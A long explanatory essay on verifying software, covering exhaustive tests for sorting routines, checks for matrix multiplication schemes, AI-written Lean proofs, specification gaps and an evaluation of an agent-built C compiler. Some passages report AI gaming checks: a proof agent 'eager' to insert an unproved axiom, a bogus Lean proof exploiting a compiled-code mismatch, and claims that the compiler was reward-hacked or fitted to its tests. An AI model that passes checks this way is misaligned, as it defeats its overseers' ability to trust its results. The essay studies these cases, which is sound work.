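The specification fully defines what a program computes, but not how long it takes. CompCert's theorem would still hold if its machine code ran a thousand times slower. Fortran's first users cared most about speed, yet researchers have tested it far less than correctness, as Italiano and Cummins note in *Finding Missed Code Size Optimizations in Compilers using LLMs* (2025). They used a language model to make small programs steadily more complicated and compared the size of the compiled code, which matters on phones and small devices. They found 24 confirmed bugs. In one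 case, a newer version of GCC produced code 36% larger than the previous version did for the same program, with no difference in what the code did.

People can still write faster code than the compiler does. In the forum post's slightly contrived example, a program that adds up five million stored numbers, hand-written assembly ran about 14 times as fast as the compiler's version. The compiler had to fetch the numbers in the order given in the source, because a different order can change how the sum rounds. The programmer knew that any order would do. Another commenter noted that rewriting the C would give the same speedup. Most people do neither, because a typical server spends its time waiting for a database. When speed does matter, programmers measure it, and a few read the machine code to see what went wrong.

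Measuring average speed is not enough when a program's running time can reveal a secret. A programmer can write a password check in C that always compares every character, so that an attacker learns nothing from how long it takes. The compiler is allowed to change it to stop at the first wrong character, because both versions return the same result for every password.

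## Sorting routines, multiplication schemes and proofs: where a check settles the matter

A routine that sorts five 32-bit numbers has 2¹⁶⁰ possible inputs, or about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸. If the routine only compares and copies the numbers, 541 tests are enough to prove that it sorts every possible input correctly. Matrix multiplication schemes and mathematical proofs have equally strong checks, and AI systems have recently produced examples of all three that hardly anyone has read.

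### Sorting five numbers

If each number in the list 70, 20, 90, 20, 50 is replaced with its rank, and equal numbers get the same rank, the result is 3, 1, 4, 1, 2. Suppose the routine runs on both lists. At the start, every place in the second run holds the rank of the number in the same place in the first. Copying preserves this match. Comparisons come out the same in both runs, because 70 is greater than 20 just as 3 is greater than 1, so both runs take the same steps. If the second run ends with 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, the first must end with 20, 20, 50, 70, 90. One test therefore covers every list with this order pattern.

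To count the patterns, choose which positions hold the smallest number and then arrange the rest. Let F(n) be the number of patterns for n numbers. F(1) is 1, and F(2) is 3, since the first number can be smaller than the second, larger or equal. Counting upwards in the same way gives F(3) = 13 and F(4) = 75. For five numbers,

**F(5) = 5 × 75 + 10 × 13 + 10 × 3 + 5 × 1 + 1 = 541.**

The term 5 × 75 counts lists with a single smallest number. That number can be in any of five positions, and the other four numbers can be arranged in 75 ways. The term 10 × 13 counts lists in which two positions share the smallest number, and so on up to the one pattern in which all five numbers are equal.

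Testers often assume that a program treats all the inputs in a group alike. For this routine, the assumption can be proved, because it may use only certain instructions. The proof would fail if an instruction could compare an input with a fixed number, such as 4,917. So a simple script still has to check the code, but only to confirm that every instruction is on a short list of permitted ones.

It is easy to get the list of tests slightly wrong. Ullrich and Hack (2024), in *Synthesis of Sorting Kernels*, argue that orders without ties are enough (120 of them for five numbers), because nobody minds which of two equal numbers comes first. But a tie can also make a program skip a step. The five instructions below, all of them from the set that Ullrich and Hack use, sort two numbers `a` and `b` with the help of a spare place `s`:

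```
cmp   a, b     compare a with b
cmovl s, a     if a was smaller, copy a into s
cmovg s, b     if a was larger, copy b into s
cmovg b, a     if a was larger, copy a into b
mov   a, s     copy s into a
```

The program returns 1, 2 for both 1, 2 and 2, 1. But if the input is 5, 5, nothing goes into `s`, and the last line overwrites `a` with whatever `s` held before. If `s` held 0, the program returns 0, 5. The three-number routine that Ullrich and Hack print handles ties correctly, but passing the six tests without ties would not have guaranteed that.

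### AlphaDev

Short sorting routines are worth improving because larger sorting programs call them repeatedly. Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues (2023), in *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning*, turned the search for better ones into a game for AlphaDev, a DeepMind system trained by trial and error. Each move added one machine instruction. The score rewarded programs that sorted the test lists correctly and used fewer instructions or less time. The test lists covered every order pattern, including ties, and AlphaDev could not use a storage location before putting a value in it.

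AlphaDev found a routine that sorts three numbers in 17 instructions, compared with 18 for the human benchmark. Its routine for four numbers matched the benchmark at 28 instructions, and its routine for five used 42 instead of 46.

One of the savings would look like a mistake to someone reading that part of the code alone. The human version computed the smallest of three numbers A, B and C, and AlphaDev's computed only the smaller of A and B. This is correct because an earlier step has already ensured that B is no larger than C. The tests run the whole routine, so they establish that it sorts correctly even if no one notices what the earlier step does.

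Mankowitz and colleagues translated the routines into C++ and offered them to libc++, a widely used library in the LLVM project. Translation can introduce mistakes, so the C++ version needs testing again, but 541 tests take a fraction of a second. The reviewers did not study the routines closely. O'Dwyer (2022), in *Introduce branchless sorting functions for sort3, sort4 and sort5*, discussed the speed measurements and added, "I, also, have not particularly reviewed this code. Just glanced briefly." Another reviewer in the LLVM discussion asked for more tests of the surrounding sort function, including tests on data other than numbers. That request was sensible, because the 541-pattern argument covers only the small routines.

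Dionne (2022) accepted the change in the same discussion that April, calling it a "no-brainer" now that the new code ran only for a few comparison methods known to benefit. Mankowitz and colleagues measured speedups of up to 70% on lists of five items and about 1.7% on lists of more than 250,000. In August 2024 the LLVM developers tidied the code and kept the new path.

Passing all the patterns proves that a routine sorts, but not that it is the shortest or the fastest. Mankowitz and colleagues reported a brute-force proof that no program for three numbers has fewer than 17 instructions. *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev* (Neri, 2023) gives one with 14 and another with 15. The shorter one has a loop and the other uses extra arithmetic instructions, so the brute-force search presumably did not consider such programs. Neri also wrote a straightforward C++ version that compilers turned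 into 18 instructions, and it ran 6% to 29% faster than AlphaDev's 17-instruction program.

AlphaDev used the same method to produce a routine that decodes whole numbers from a compact format Google uses to store data. Its version was about three times as fast as the human one. The team checked correctness on 80 inputs chosen to cover common uses. A decoder does arithmetic on the bits of its input, so ranks don't determine its behaviour. AlphaDev's decoder came with no proof like the one for sorting, so the 80 results don't establish that it is correct on all other inputs.

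### Longer lists

The number of patterns grows quickly with the length of the list. Eight numbers have 545,835, and a thousand have far too many to test. But programs of an even simpler form need far fewer tests. A program that only takes the smaller or the larger of two values, over and over, sorts every list if it sorts every list of zeros and ones. For five numbers, that means 32 tests instead of 541.

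To see why, suppose the program wrongly puts 27 before 18, and we run it again with every input of 27 or more replaced by 1 and every smaller input replaced by 0. Taking the smaller or larger of two values gives the same result whether we make the replacement before or after, so the program must now put a 1 before a 0. Any mistake on ordinary numbers therefore also occurs on some list of zeros and ones.

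Whether testing a sorting program on zeros and ones is enough depends on the program's form. AlphaDev's instructions compare in one step and copy in another, and its developers found a 26-instruction program that sorts every four-item list of zeros and ones but fails on 4, 3, 2, 1.

The sorting library djbsort (2026) uses the principle to check its own machine code, so its users need not trust the compiler. For each list length, a tool follows the compiled code and rewrites it as a series of "smaller of" and "larger of" operations. The tool rejects any code it cannot rewrite this way, even if the code is correct. It then splits the program into steps that each merge two sorted lists into one. Each merge needs very few tests; for example, four are enough for merging three numbers with five. Four versions of the library passed for every length from 0 to 1,024, which took 71 minutes on a large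 server.

The tests for merging come from a mathematical result. According to djbsort's documentation, the list published in 1987 was missing one test. A correct list appeared in 2007. Anyone who used the 1987 list could have accepted a faulty program that passed every test, so somebody has to read the argument that a small set of tests is complete. They only have to read it once, because the result applies to any number of programs.

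### Multiplying matrices

A matrix is a grid of numbers, and running a neural network consists largely of multiplying matrices. To multiply two 2×2 grids A and B, one combines the rows of A with the columns of B. The bottom right entry of the result, for example, is

**c₂₂ = a₂₁b₁₂ + a₂₂b₂₂.**

Each of the four entries takes two multiplications, eight in all. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven:

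```
m1 = (a11 + a22)(b11 + b22)       c11 = m1 + m4 - m5 + m7
m2 = (a21 + a22) b11              c12 = m3 + m5
m3 = a11 (b12 - b22)              c21 = m2 + m4
m4 = a22 (b21 - b11)              c22 = m1 - m2 + m3 + m6
m5 = (a11 + a12) b22
m6 = (a21 - a11)(b11 + b12)
m7 = (a12 - a22)(b21 + b22)
```

Reading this list gives little idea of why it works, but checking it is easy. If you multiply out the brackets, each result becomes a weighted sum of products, each pairing one entry of A with one entry of B. There are 16 such products and four results, so you have 64 coefficients to compare with the correct values.

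For example, the product a₁₁b₂₂ should not appear in c₂₂, so its coefficient there must be 0. The product appears in m₁ with coefficient +1 and in m₃ with coefficient −1, and in neither m₂ nor m₆. Since c₂₂ = m₁ − m₂ + m₃ + m₆, the total is 1 − 0 − 1 + 0 = 0, as required.

All 64 equations have the same form. Number the entries of each grid from 1 to 4. Let u(r, i) be the coefficient of entry i of A in multiplication r, let v(r, j) be the coefficient of entry j of B, and let w(r, k) be the coefficient of multiplication r in result k. The scheme is correct exactly when, for every i, j and k,

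**Σᵣ u(r, i) × v(r, j) × w(r, k) = t(i, j, k),**

where t is 1 if that product belongs in that result and 0 if it does not.

If all the equations hold, the scheme and the ordinary method are the same formula written in two ways, so they agree on every input. If an equation for entry i of A and entry j of B fails, the scheme gives a wrong answer when those two entries are 1 and all the others are 0. Running the scheme on 16 pairs of grids therefore checks all 64 equations for 2×2 grids. For 4×4 grids there are 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 equations, and 256 runs check them all.

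Strassen's scheme always keeps numbers from A to the left of numbers from B, so it also works when the entries are themselves grids, for which the order of multiplication matters. Two 4×4 grids can be multiplied by dividing each into four 2×2 blocks and using the scheme at both levels, which takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of 64.

In May 2025 Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve found a scheme with 48 multiplications. AlphaEvolve uses language models to propose changes to a program, runs each new version, and keeps the ones that score well. As Novikov and colleagues describe in *AlphaEvolve* (2025), it improved a program that searched for schemes rather than writing the scheme directly. Nobody needs to understand that program to trust the scheme, because the scheme can be checked against the 4,096 equations.

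Saving one multiplication in 49 matters more on larger grids, because the scheme can be applied at every level. A grid with 1,024 rows and columns has five levels, so the saving grows to about 10%. A method that Abraham Waksman published in 1970 needs only 46 multiplications for a 4×4 grid, but it relies on swapping the order of factors, so it doesn't work on blocks.

AlphaEvolve's scheme used complex numbers, which include the square root of −1. Within weeks, *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025) removed them. It transforms the grids in a way that cancels out in the final answer, so the new scheme is also correct. The paper does the same with another AlphaEvolve scheme, which multiplies a 3×4 grid by a 4×7 grid. There, the transformation multiplies some rows and columns by the square root of −1, and the new scheme contains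 only ordinary fractions. A reader who doubts the algebra can test that scheme directly by checking 7,056 equations.

The equations assume exact arithmetic, but computers usually round. Suppose a₁₁ and b₁₁ are both a billion and all the other entries are 1. The correct value of c₂₂ is 1 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 2, and the ordinary method gets it right. Strassen's scheme first computes

- m₁ = 1,000,000,001² = 1,000,000,002,000,000,001
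- m₂ = 2,000,000,000
- m₃ = 0
- m₆ = −999,999,999,999,999,999

With exact arithmetic, m₁ − m₂ + m₃ + m₆ is 2. Standard 64-bit floating-point arithmetic gives 0 because it keeps only about 16 digits, so m₁ loses its final 1 and m₆ becomes −1,000,000,000,000,000,000.

Schemes that satisfy the same equations can differ in accuracy. *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (2026) presents another scheme with 48 multiplications that improves accuracy. The equations also leave out additions and the time spent moving numbers in and out of memory, which often determines a program's speed.

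### Proofs that nobody has read

Sorting routines and multiplication schemes are unusual because a few hundred or a few thousand cases settle everything. A proof can cover infinitely many inputs in programs with no such simple form, and a computer can check it. Lean is a programming language for writing such proofs. Here is a very small one:

```
theorem double_is_even : ∀ n : Nat, ∃ k : Nat, n + n = k + k :=
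  fun n => ⟨n, rfl⟩
```

The first line states that for every whole number n there is a whole number k such that n + n = k + k. The second line is the proof, which sets k to n and uses `rfl`, the term for a proof that two sides are identical. Lean's kernel, the small program that checks whether proofs are valid, substitutes n for k, gets n + n on both sides, and accepts the proof. If the proof had set k to n + 1 instead, the kernel would have compared n + n with (n + 1) + (n + 1) and rejected it.

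Longer proofs use theorems that the kernel has already accepted, and the kernel checks that each one applies. The result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof, how many attempts they made, or whether they understood it. An AI that generates enough candidate programs will get a bad one past random tests, but a correct kernel rejects every invalid proof, however many the AI submits.

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, after a reviewer's question exposed a gap that took him a year to repair. In September 2026 Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* announced the first complete computer-checked proof. Dozens of Claude agents wrote its 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days. People occasionally suggested priorities, but Anthropic reports that they wrote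 no mathematics, and no Lean beyond the one-line statement of the theorem.

Reading it at one line per second, eight hours a day, would take about 450 days. The code is also untidy, with about 7% of its lines, not counting boilerplate, coming from failed early attempts. This would be worrying in an ordinary program, but here it affects only people who want to learn from the proof or build on it.

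A person still has to read the theorem's statement, because the kernel would also have accepted a proof of a theorem with a similar name but an extra condition. Anthropic used a comparator, a program that checks whether two statements match, to confirm that the theorem was the same as the version of Fermat's Last Theorem in Mathlib, Lean's main community library. Many mathematicians had been able to inspect that version long before Claude started.

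Other theorems leave more to read. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (October 2026) describes a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. AI agents directed by Axiom's staff produced 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days, and Cureton, Ilin and colleagues state in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that Lean's kernel checked every logical step. The team had to resolve 34 noteworthy problems in the published record. The most substantial was an issue in a published argument, and the team took a different route.

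The classification theorem states that every finite simple group is on a certain list. The list includes sixteen infinite families built from finite number systems and 26 exceptional groups, and each needs a definition. *Formal Abstract of the CFSG* (van Doorn, 2019) states the theorem in Lean without a proof, and even that took a library of definitions.

A proof rules out some mistakes in definitions. If a definition left a real group off the list, the theorem would be false and nobody could prove it. But if a definition was too broad and put extra groups on the list, the theorem would still be true and would be easier to prove. A definition that covered every group would make the theorem trivial. Readers should therefore look hardest for mistakes that make the statement too weak.

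### False passes

A proof in Lean can also assume something without proving it, by declaring an axiom. In January 2026 a mathematician tried an AI proof agent on a small problem and found it "rather eager to give up and use an axiom" (Lean community, 2026). He admitted that he had probably stated the theorem incorrectly, so there may have been no proof without an added axiom. An agent can use this shortcut to get Lean to accept its proof, but the shortcut is easy to detect because Lean has a command that prints every axiom a proof depends on. The Fermat proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms.

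In September 2026, Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed how a false proof can fool people who skip that command. Its engineers wrote a bogus proof of a few lines, and Lean displayed it as if it were correct. The proof used a function that extracts part of a text. When the requested part starts at an extremely high position, the function's logical definition in Lean returns an empty text, but the compiled version returned the whole original text. Together, the two results implied that an empty text equals one that isn't empty, and anything can be proved from a contradiction.

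The kernel was not at fault, because the bogus proof used an option that runs compiled code and accepts the answer without checking it. The printed list of axioms showed that the proof used this option. The Lean team fixed the memory fault behind the proof in about three hours, and the remaining mismatch in five days.

The same mismatch affects ordinary software. A proof about a Lean program covers its logical definition, but users run the compiled version. Someone could have proved a text-processing program correct in any stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1 and still have received the wrong text from this function. CompCert closes this gap for C, but most proofs about programs assume that the compiler is correct.

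### Proving the wrong thing about a program

A theorem about a program needs a specification, and even the one for sorting is easy to get wrong. Imperial College London's *The Specification Spectrum* recommends replacing tests on particular examples with properties that must hold for every input, and illustrates this with a test for a function called `my_sort`. A tool generates thousands of random lists, and the test checks that each number in the result is no larger than the next one. This function passes:

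```
def my_sort(lst):
    return []
```

An empty list has no neighbouring pairs, so none can be in the wrong order. A function that always returns an empty list therefore meets the specification on every input. One can prove this in a line or two, and Lean's kernel would correctly accept the proof. The essay's older-style test, which checks that the list 1, 3, 2 comes out as 1, 2, 3, would have caught the fault.

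Some repairs still leave gaps. If the result must have the same length as the input, a function can return a list of zeros. If it must also contain the same values, it can turn 3, 1, 3 into 1, 1, 3. Ullrich and Hack write the condition correctly. If r is the input and o is the output, both of length n, then

**oᵢ ≤ oᵢ₊₁ for every i from 1 to n − 1, and every value x occurs as often in o as in r.**

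Even this condition allows permutation sort, which is impractically slow. It also doesn't specify how to order records with equal keys. A customer who sorts orders by date may expect two orders from the same day to stay in the sequence they arrived in.

Researchers have found such gaps in much larger systems. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs in three systems that run across several computers and whose developers had proved them correct. The researchers found the bugs by reading and testing the code, and some of the bugs crashed servers or returned wrong results. None were in the protocols that the proofs covered. Eleven were in the code connecting the proved part to the operating system and the network, three in specifications, and two in the tools that did the checking.

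Those results count strongly in favour of proof, since the proved protocols held up when people looked for faults in them. The authors still had to read the code around the proofs, because a proof holds only under its assumptions, for instance about how a network delivers messages, and someone who never looks at that code won't know whether the assumptions are true.

### AI and verified software

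For decades the main objection to proving software correct was the labour. Verifying the 8,700 lines of C in seL4, a small operating system core, took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, according to Kleppmann (2025) in *Prediction: AI will make formal verification go mainstream*. The tools were also unpleasant to learn. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* quotes the computer scientist Nick Benton, who wrote in 2006 that he had "rarely felt as stupid and frustrated" as in his first weeks with one of them.

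Kleppmann argued that AI would make proofs easier to produce, and that AI-generated code would make them more necessary, because people would rather have a proof than review the code themselves. He said it would not matter if a model wrote a nonsensical proof, because the checker would reject it and the model could try again.

Language models could already write many proofs of program correctness in 2025. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave models 12,504 formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs. The models succeeded on 82% of those in Dafny, a language that automates much of the proving, and on 27% of those in Lean. The Lean figure is now out of date, because a year later agents wrote tens of millions of lines of Lean in under a month. The objection that proofs take too much labour is therefore much weaker than it was.

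Writing the specification is a different skill. In another 2025 benchmark, *VERINA*, Ye and colleagues asked models to produce specifications as well as code and proofs. The best model wrote a specification that was neither too strict nor too loose on only about half of the tasks. Newer models will do better, but the kernel cannot help them with specifications as it does with proofs. It rejects invalid proofs, but it cannot check whether a valid theorem is the one the user wanted.

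Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, argues for proof in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026). His main example is zlib, a widely used data compression library. A colleague had Claude rewrite it in Lean and prove that decompressing a compressed file always gives back the original. This is about as good as specifications get, because it fits on a line and anyone can see why it matters, but it is incomplete. A "compressor" that leaves every file unchanged would satisfy it. Combining the theorem with ordinary tests checks much more than either does alone. Measuring the size of a few compressed files would expose the fake compressor, and opening them with an older version of zlib would show whether the format is right.

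Compression, sorting and compiling all have specifications far shorter than the programs that implement them. For many other programs, according to Imperial College London, a complete specification is "often significantly harder and longer than writing the application itself". Someone would then have to read the specification instead of the code, and a long document in formal logic is no easier to read than Python. An application may also have requirements that nobody can write down in advance.

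A team can still prove part of what it wants. Galois notes that Amazon runs an automatic solver a billion times a day in its security controls for stored data. The solver handles only questions in a simple logical language, which makes it predictable enough for this use. The shop from the earlier example could prove that its program never refunds more than the customer paid, for any order and any date. Nobody would then need to read the code to rule out such a refund, even if a fraudster were searching for an order that triggered one. But a program that refunds nothing would also pass, and the proof would not cover the payment company's software, which might receive one refund request and pay it twice.

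## Claude's C compiler: what its test suites missed

Few large programs have better tests than a C compiler. Compiler developers have collected tricky C programs for decades, and anyone unsure what a program should do can compile it with GCC and run it. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026), Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, describes giving tests of this kind to 16 AI agents and leaving them to write a compiler.

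The agents were copies of Claude Opus 4.6, each running in a loop that started it on a new task as soon as it finished the last one. An agent claimed a task by putting a text file in a shared folder. The agents wrote about 100,000 lines of Rust over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, for just under $20,000. The resulting compiler, CCC, produces machine code for x86, ARM and RISC-V processors. It passed 99% of the GCC torture tests, a standard set of C programs that compilers tend to get wrong. It could also compile the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system), the databases SQLite and PostgreSQL, the video software FFmpeg and the game Doom.

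Many of these programs have their own tests. According to Anthropic's *CCC*, the project's documentation, PostgreSQL passed all 237 of its regression tests when compiled with CCC. Claude wrote that document too, except for one paragraph in which a person warns, "I do not recommend you use this code!" because nobody has validated it.

Carlini put most of the effort into the tests and tools around the agents, writing that the program that judges their work has to be "nearly perfect, otherwise Claude will solve the wrong problem". Carlini looked for good test suites, wrote scripts to build well-known open-source programs, and added tests for mistakes the agents made. To save time, an agent could run a random 1% or 10% of the tests. Each agent kept the same sample, so it could tell when it had broken something. The samples differed between agents so that together they covered all the tests.

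### GCC as an oracle for the Linux kernel

While hundreds of separate tests were failing, each agent could pick a different one. This stopped working with the Linux kernel, a single program made of thousands of source files. All 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote each other's fixes.

Carlini's solution was to mix the output of two compilers in one kernel:

1. Choose a random set of files for CCC and compile all the others with GCC.
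2. Run the kernel. If it works, the fault is not in the chosen files.
3. If it fails, recompile some of the chosen files with GCC and run it again, until the failure points to particular files.

If CCC compiled 64 of the kernel's files and got one wrong, an agent can narrow the search by recompiling 32 of the 64 with GCC. If the kernel then works, the bad file was among those 32; otherwise, it is among the other 32. The agent can find the file in six rounds of halving. Because each agent starts from a different random set, the agents now find different bugs and can work at the same time.

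Halving fails when two files work separately but not together. Suppose CCC sometimes leaves garbage in the upper half of a 64-bit register when one file passes a 32-bit number to another, and sometimes reads that upper half. If GCC does neither, each file works when GCC compiles the other, and the kernel breaks only when CCC compiles both. Carlini had to use delta debugging, which systematically tries smaller and smaller combinations, to find such pairs.

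With this method, nobody had to know what the correct machine code for any file looked like. But it needed GCC, which people had spent almost forty years improving, and most new programs have no comparable existing program to borrow parts from. The test also checked only whether the kernel worked, so it missed any line that CCC miscompiled but the kernel didn't run during the test.

GCC also did some of the compiling. An x86 computer starts up in an old 16-bit mode, and Linux allows 32 kilobytes for the code that runs in it. CCC's compiled code for this part took more than 60 kilobytes, so Claude used GCC for it. Carlini's demonstration also used GCC's assembler and linker, which turn assembly into machine code and join the compiled files into one program. *CCC vs GCC* (2026) reports an independent attempt in which CCC compiled every C file in the kernel, but the linker could not join the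 files because CCC had written incorrect entries in the tables that linkers use.

### Random programs

Soon after the release, a report on the project's GitHub page gave a much worse result. CCC had miscompiled 14 of 101 random programs from Csmith, the generator that Yang and colleagues used to find bugs in GCC and LLVM, and 5 of 101 from a newer generator called YARPGen. John Regehr, whose research group built both tools, decided to find out how wrong the compiler was. YARPGen works out what each program should print as it writes it, so it needs no second compiler for comparison. In a March post, Regehr (2026) describes running it against CCC and shrinking each program that failed to a few lines. The heart of one of them is a division:

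```
unsigned a = 3357492005;    32 bits, never negative
int b;                      32 bits, may be negative
b = a / (long)3;            divide in 64 bits, drop the fraction
```

The rest of the program mixes `b` into a checksum that starts at zero, then prints the checksum. A third of 3,357,492,005, rounded down, is 1,119,164,001, so the program should print 1119164001, but the version compiled by CCC printed something else.

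Regehr doesn't say what it printed or which repair fixed it, but one of the repairs fits. Division is slow, so compilers usually replace division by a fixed number with a multiplication. To divide by 3, the machine code can multiply by 1,431,655,766 and drop the last 32 bits of the result, which divides it by 2³². The multiplier is slightly more than a third of 2³², so the answer is slightly too large before rounding down. For numbers below 2³¹, or about 2.1 billion, the excess never changes the rounded answer, and a signed 32-bit number can't be larger than that. But `a` is unsigned and about 3.4 billion. The shortcut gives 1,119,164,002.19, which rounds down to 1,119,164,002, one too many. According to the summary of the repair, CCC had marked many unsigned numbers as small enough for the signed shortcut when they were not.

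If this was the cause, ordinary tests were unlikely to find it. The shortcut correctly divides every whole number from zero up to 2.1 billion and two-thirds of the larger ones. A database can pass hundreds of tests without dividing a number that the shortcut gets wrong.

Regehr doesn't program in Rust, so he asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to fix each bug and add a test for it. Codex had only the shortened programs and two good compilers to compare with. It made 11 fixes, and according to its own summaries, ten of the bugs involved confusion about the size or sign of a number. Regehr calls them the sort of mistake people make when they write a C compiler without reading the standard closely, and doesn't think his group ever found one like them in GCC. Codex went badly wrong once, when a shortened program contained undefined behaviour and so had no correct output. Regehr noticed and discarded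 the change.

After the eleventh fix, YARPGen ran overnight, for around 200,000 tests, without finding a miscompilation. Csmith then did the same. The Csmith result is more impressive because no Csmith program had guided the fixes, which made it in effect a held-out test. The observed failure rate on Csmith programs fell from about 14% to zero across around 200,000 programs.

By the rule of three, 200,000 runs without a failure put the failure rate below 3/200,000, or about 1 in 67,000, with 95% confidence. That bound applies to programs drawn from the same generator. Livinskii, Babokin and Regehr (2020), who built YARPGen, warn that a generator stops finding bugs because its biases keep it away from parts of the compiler, even though bugs remain. After Csmith seemed to have stopped finding bugs in GCC and LLVM, other methods found many that it had missed.

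CCC has at least one known fault that this testing cannot expose. C programmers use `_Atomic` to mark a variable that several tasks share, so that each update happens in one indivisible step. According to its documentation, CCC accepts `_Atomic` but treats the variable as an ordinary one. If the variable holds 5 and two tasks each add one at the same moment, both may read 5 and write 6, losing one of the additions. The programs that Csmith and YARPGen generate have only one task, so their updates never overlap.

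The clean runs also reveal little about how Codex fixed the bugs. It could have corrected the causes or added special cases to work around them, and anyone who later changes the code would want to know which. Regehr asks himself whether the fixes were good in any sense beyond seeming to work, and answers that he doesn't know, adding, "I don't care to try to understand a vibe coded C compiler." Vibe coding means having an AI write code and not reading it.

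### Programs that a compiler should reject

A compiler should translate valid programs correctly and report errors in invalid ones. For *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler*, Derek Jones, who has worked as a compiler writer, tested CCC on examples from his book, which analyses the C standard sentence by sentence. CCC handled rare and unusual features of C well. Its main weakness was that it accepted some invalid programs, such as ones that did arithmetic on whole structs or declared two variables with the same name in the same scope.

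*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tested CCC with a benchmark for coding agents. CCC passed 97.8% of the 46 simple tests and 83.3% of the 299 harder ones. Of the harder tests, 88 combined several features of C, 150 came from the GCC torture suite and 61 contained errors that a compiler should report. CCC failed about 50 of the harder tests, and nearly all of those were tests containing errors. For example, it compiled, without reporting an error, a program that defines a function to add two numbers and then calls it with three.

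A person who writes this has probably misremembered the function or meant to call a different one. GCC rejects the code. CCC compiles it into a program that ignores the third number or does something stranger, and the programmer may not discover the mistake until later, or may never discover it.

The torture tests check that valid programs produce the right output, so they never check for error messages. CCC's own tests couldn't easily check for them either. Each consists of a C program, the text it should print and the exit code it should return, and a program that shouldn't compile never runs to produce either.

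Jones instead suspects the training data, because most published source code compiles, so a model is trained on few examples of the errors a compiler must report. Both explanations could be true, but the gap in the tests would have been easier to close. Jones points to a free collection of tests for the 80 clauses of the C standard that specify what a compiler must reject. Carlini's agents were good at making failing tests pass, and would probably have made the compiler pass many of these if someone had added them.

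Zhao and colleagues call the difference between CCC's two scores reward hacking. That stretches the term, because CCC's developers never used their benchmark, and the torture programs among the 299 were not new to CCC. An incomplete specification explains the result better. Zhao and colleagues also describe CCC as the product of continuous supervision, and conclude that careful human supervision doesn't prevent such gaps. But according to Carlini and the project's documentation, the agents worked without continuous supervision.

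### Speed and further work

Carlini had asked for an optimising compiler and assigned one agent to make the compiled programs efficient. But the integration tests checked only a program's printed output and exit code, so a slow program could still pass. Carlini found that CCC with all optimisations on produced less efficient code than GCC with all optimisations off.

*Evaluating Claude’s C Compiler Against GCC* (2026) shows why CCC's compiled code runs slower than GCC's. For a function that adds two numbers, GCC's optimised version consists of one addition and a return. CCC's version copies both numbers to memory, reads them back, and then adds them. In longer programs, it makes similar trips to memory after nearly every step.

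*Embracing AI with Claude's C Compiler*, an April Fools' article from the website Chips and Cheese, reports real measurements of CCC on the eight C programs in SPEC CPU2017, a standard set of benchmarks. On average, the programs lost more than 70% of their performance when compiled with CCC instead of GCC, so a ten-minute job would take over half an hour. One of the eight, which is itself a version of GCC, crashed every time on an ARM processor and finished only some of its runs on x86. The benchmarks were meant to measure speed, but they probably also exposed a miscompilation.

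The speed of code compiled by CCC varies a lot with the program. Gnanasekaran, in *Benchmarking Claude C Compiler*, timed a program that simulates a simple computer. CCC's version took 2.76 times as long as GCC's optimised version but was 12% faster than its unoptimised one, a better result than Carlini's general verdict. *CCC vs GCC* reports that SQLite compiled with CCC gave correct answers but ran between 737 and 158,000 times slower than with GCC, a far larger slowdown than the other benchmarks found.

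If a program computes `a + b` twice, a good compiler works it out once and reuses the result. CCC's source contains code for this optimisation, but when Jones looked at the machine code for a few cases, it still did the sum twice. Tests that compare outputs can't catch this, because the answers are the same either way.

Tests of output don't measure the quality of the design either. Chris Lattner, who created LLVM, read the source for *The Claude C Compiler* (2026) and compared it to what a strong team of undergraduates might build early in a project. Most of it follows textbooks and existing compilers. But part of CCC's optimiser works on the finished assembly text, whereas compilers normally optimise a program in an internal form that records what each value means. Much of that information is gone by the time the assembly is written. One of the 11 bugs that Codex fixed was in a pass that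 matches patterns in assembly. The pass merged a comparison with a later jump even when an instruction between them had overwritten the comparison's result.

Near the end of the project, new features often broke old ones, so Carlini enforced the tests on every change. This stopped the agents from adding broken code but didn't make the compiler easier to extend. Carlini tried hard to remove several of CCC's limitations and reported that new features and fixes still frequently broke what already worked. Codex had less trouble with its 11 fixes a few weeks later, but they were small repairs and none added a feature. Several models have come out since Opus 4.6, and a newer one might get further with the same code.

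### Was the compiler fitted to its tests?

Lattner thought CCC's design showed signs of "optimization toward passing tests rather than building general abstractions". His main evidence was that CCC seemed not to read system headers, the files that describe a computer's standard functions, and to have built in whatever its tests needed from them. He concluded that CCC would not generalise well beyond its test suite.

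The claim about headers looks mistaken. According to the documentation, CCC relies on the headers installed on the computer. In *Evaluating Claude's C Compiler Against GCC*, a short test program grew to 3,361 lines when CCC expanded the headers it used. The prediction was partly right, since the compiler as released failed on about one Csmith program in seven. But if the agents had built it around their test programs, a few small repairs would not have been enough. Regehr says it could easily have been "irrevocably specialized for its initial testing environment", with a structure that could never handle C in general. In fact, eleven fixes were enough for the part of C that his tools cover. Jones's rare features and Zhao's combined ones, over 97% of which CCC handled correctly in valid programs, also suggest that the agents did not build CCC around their tests.

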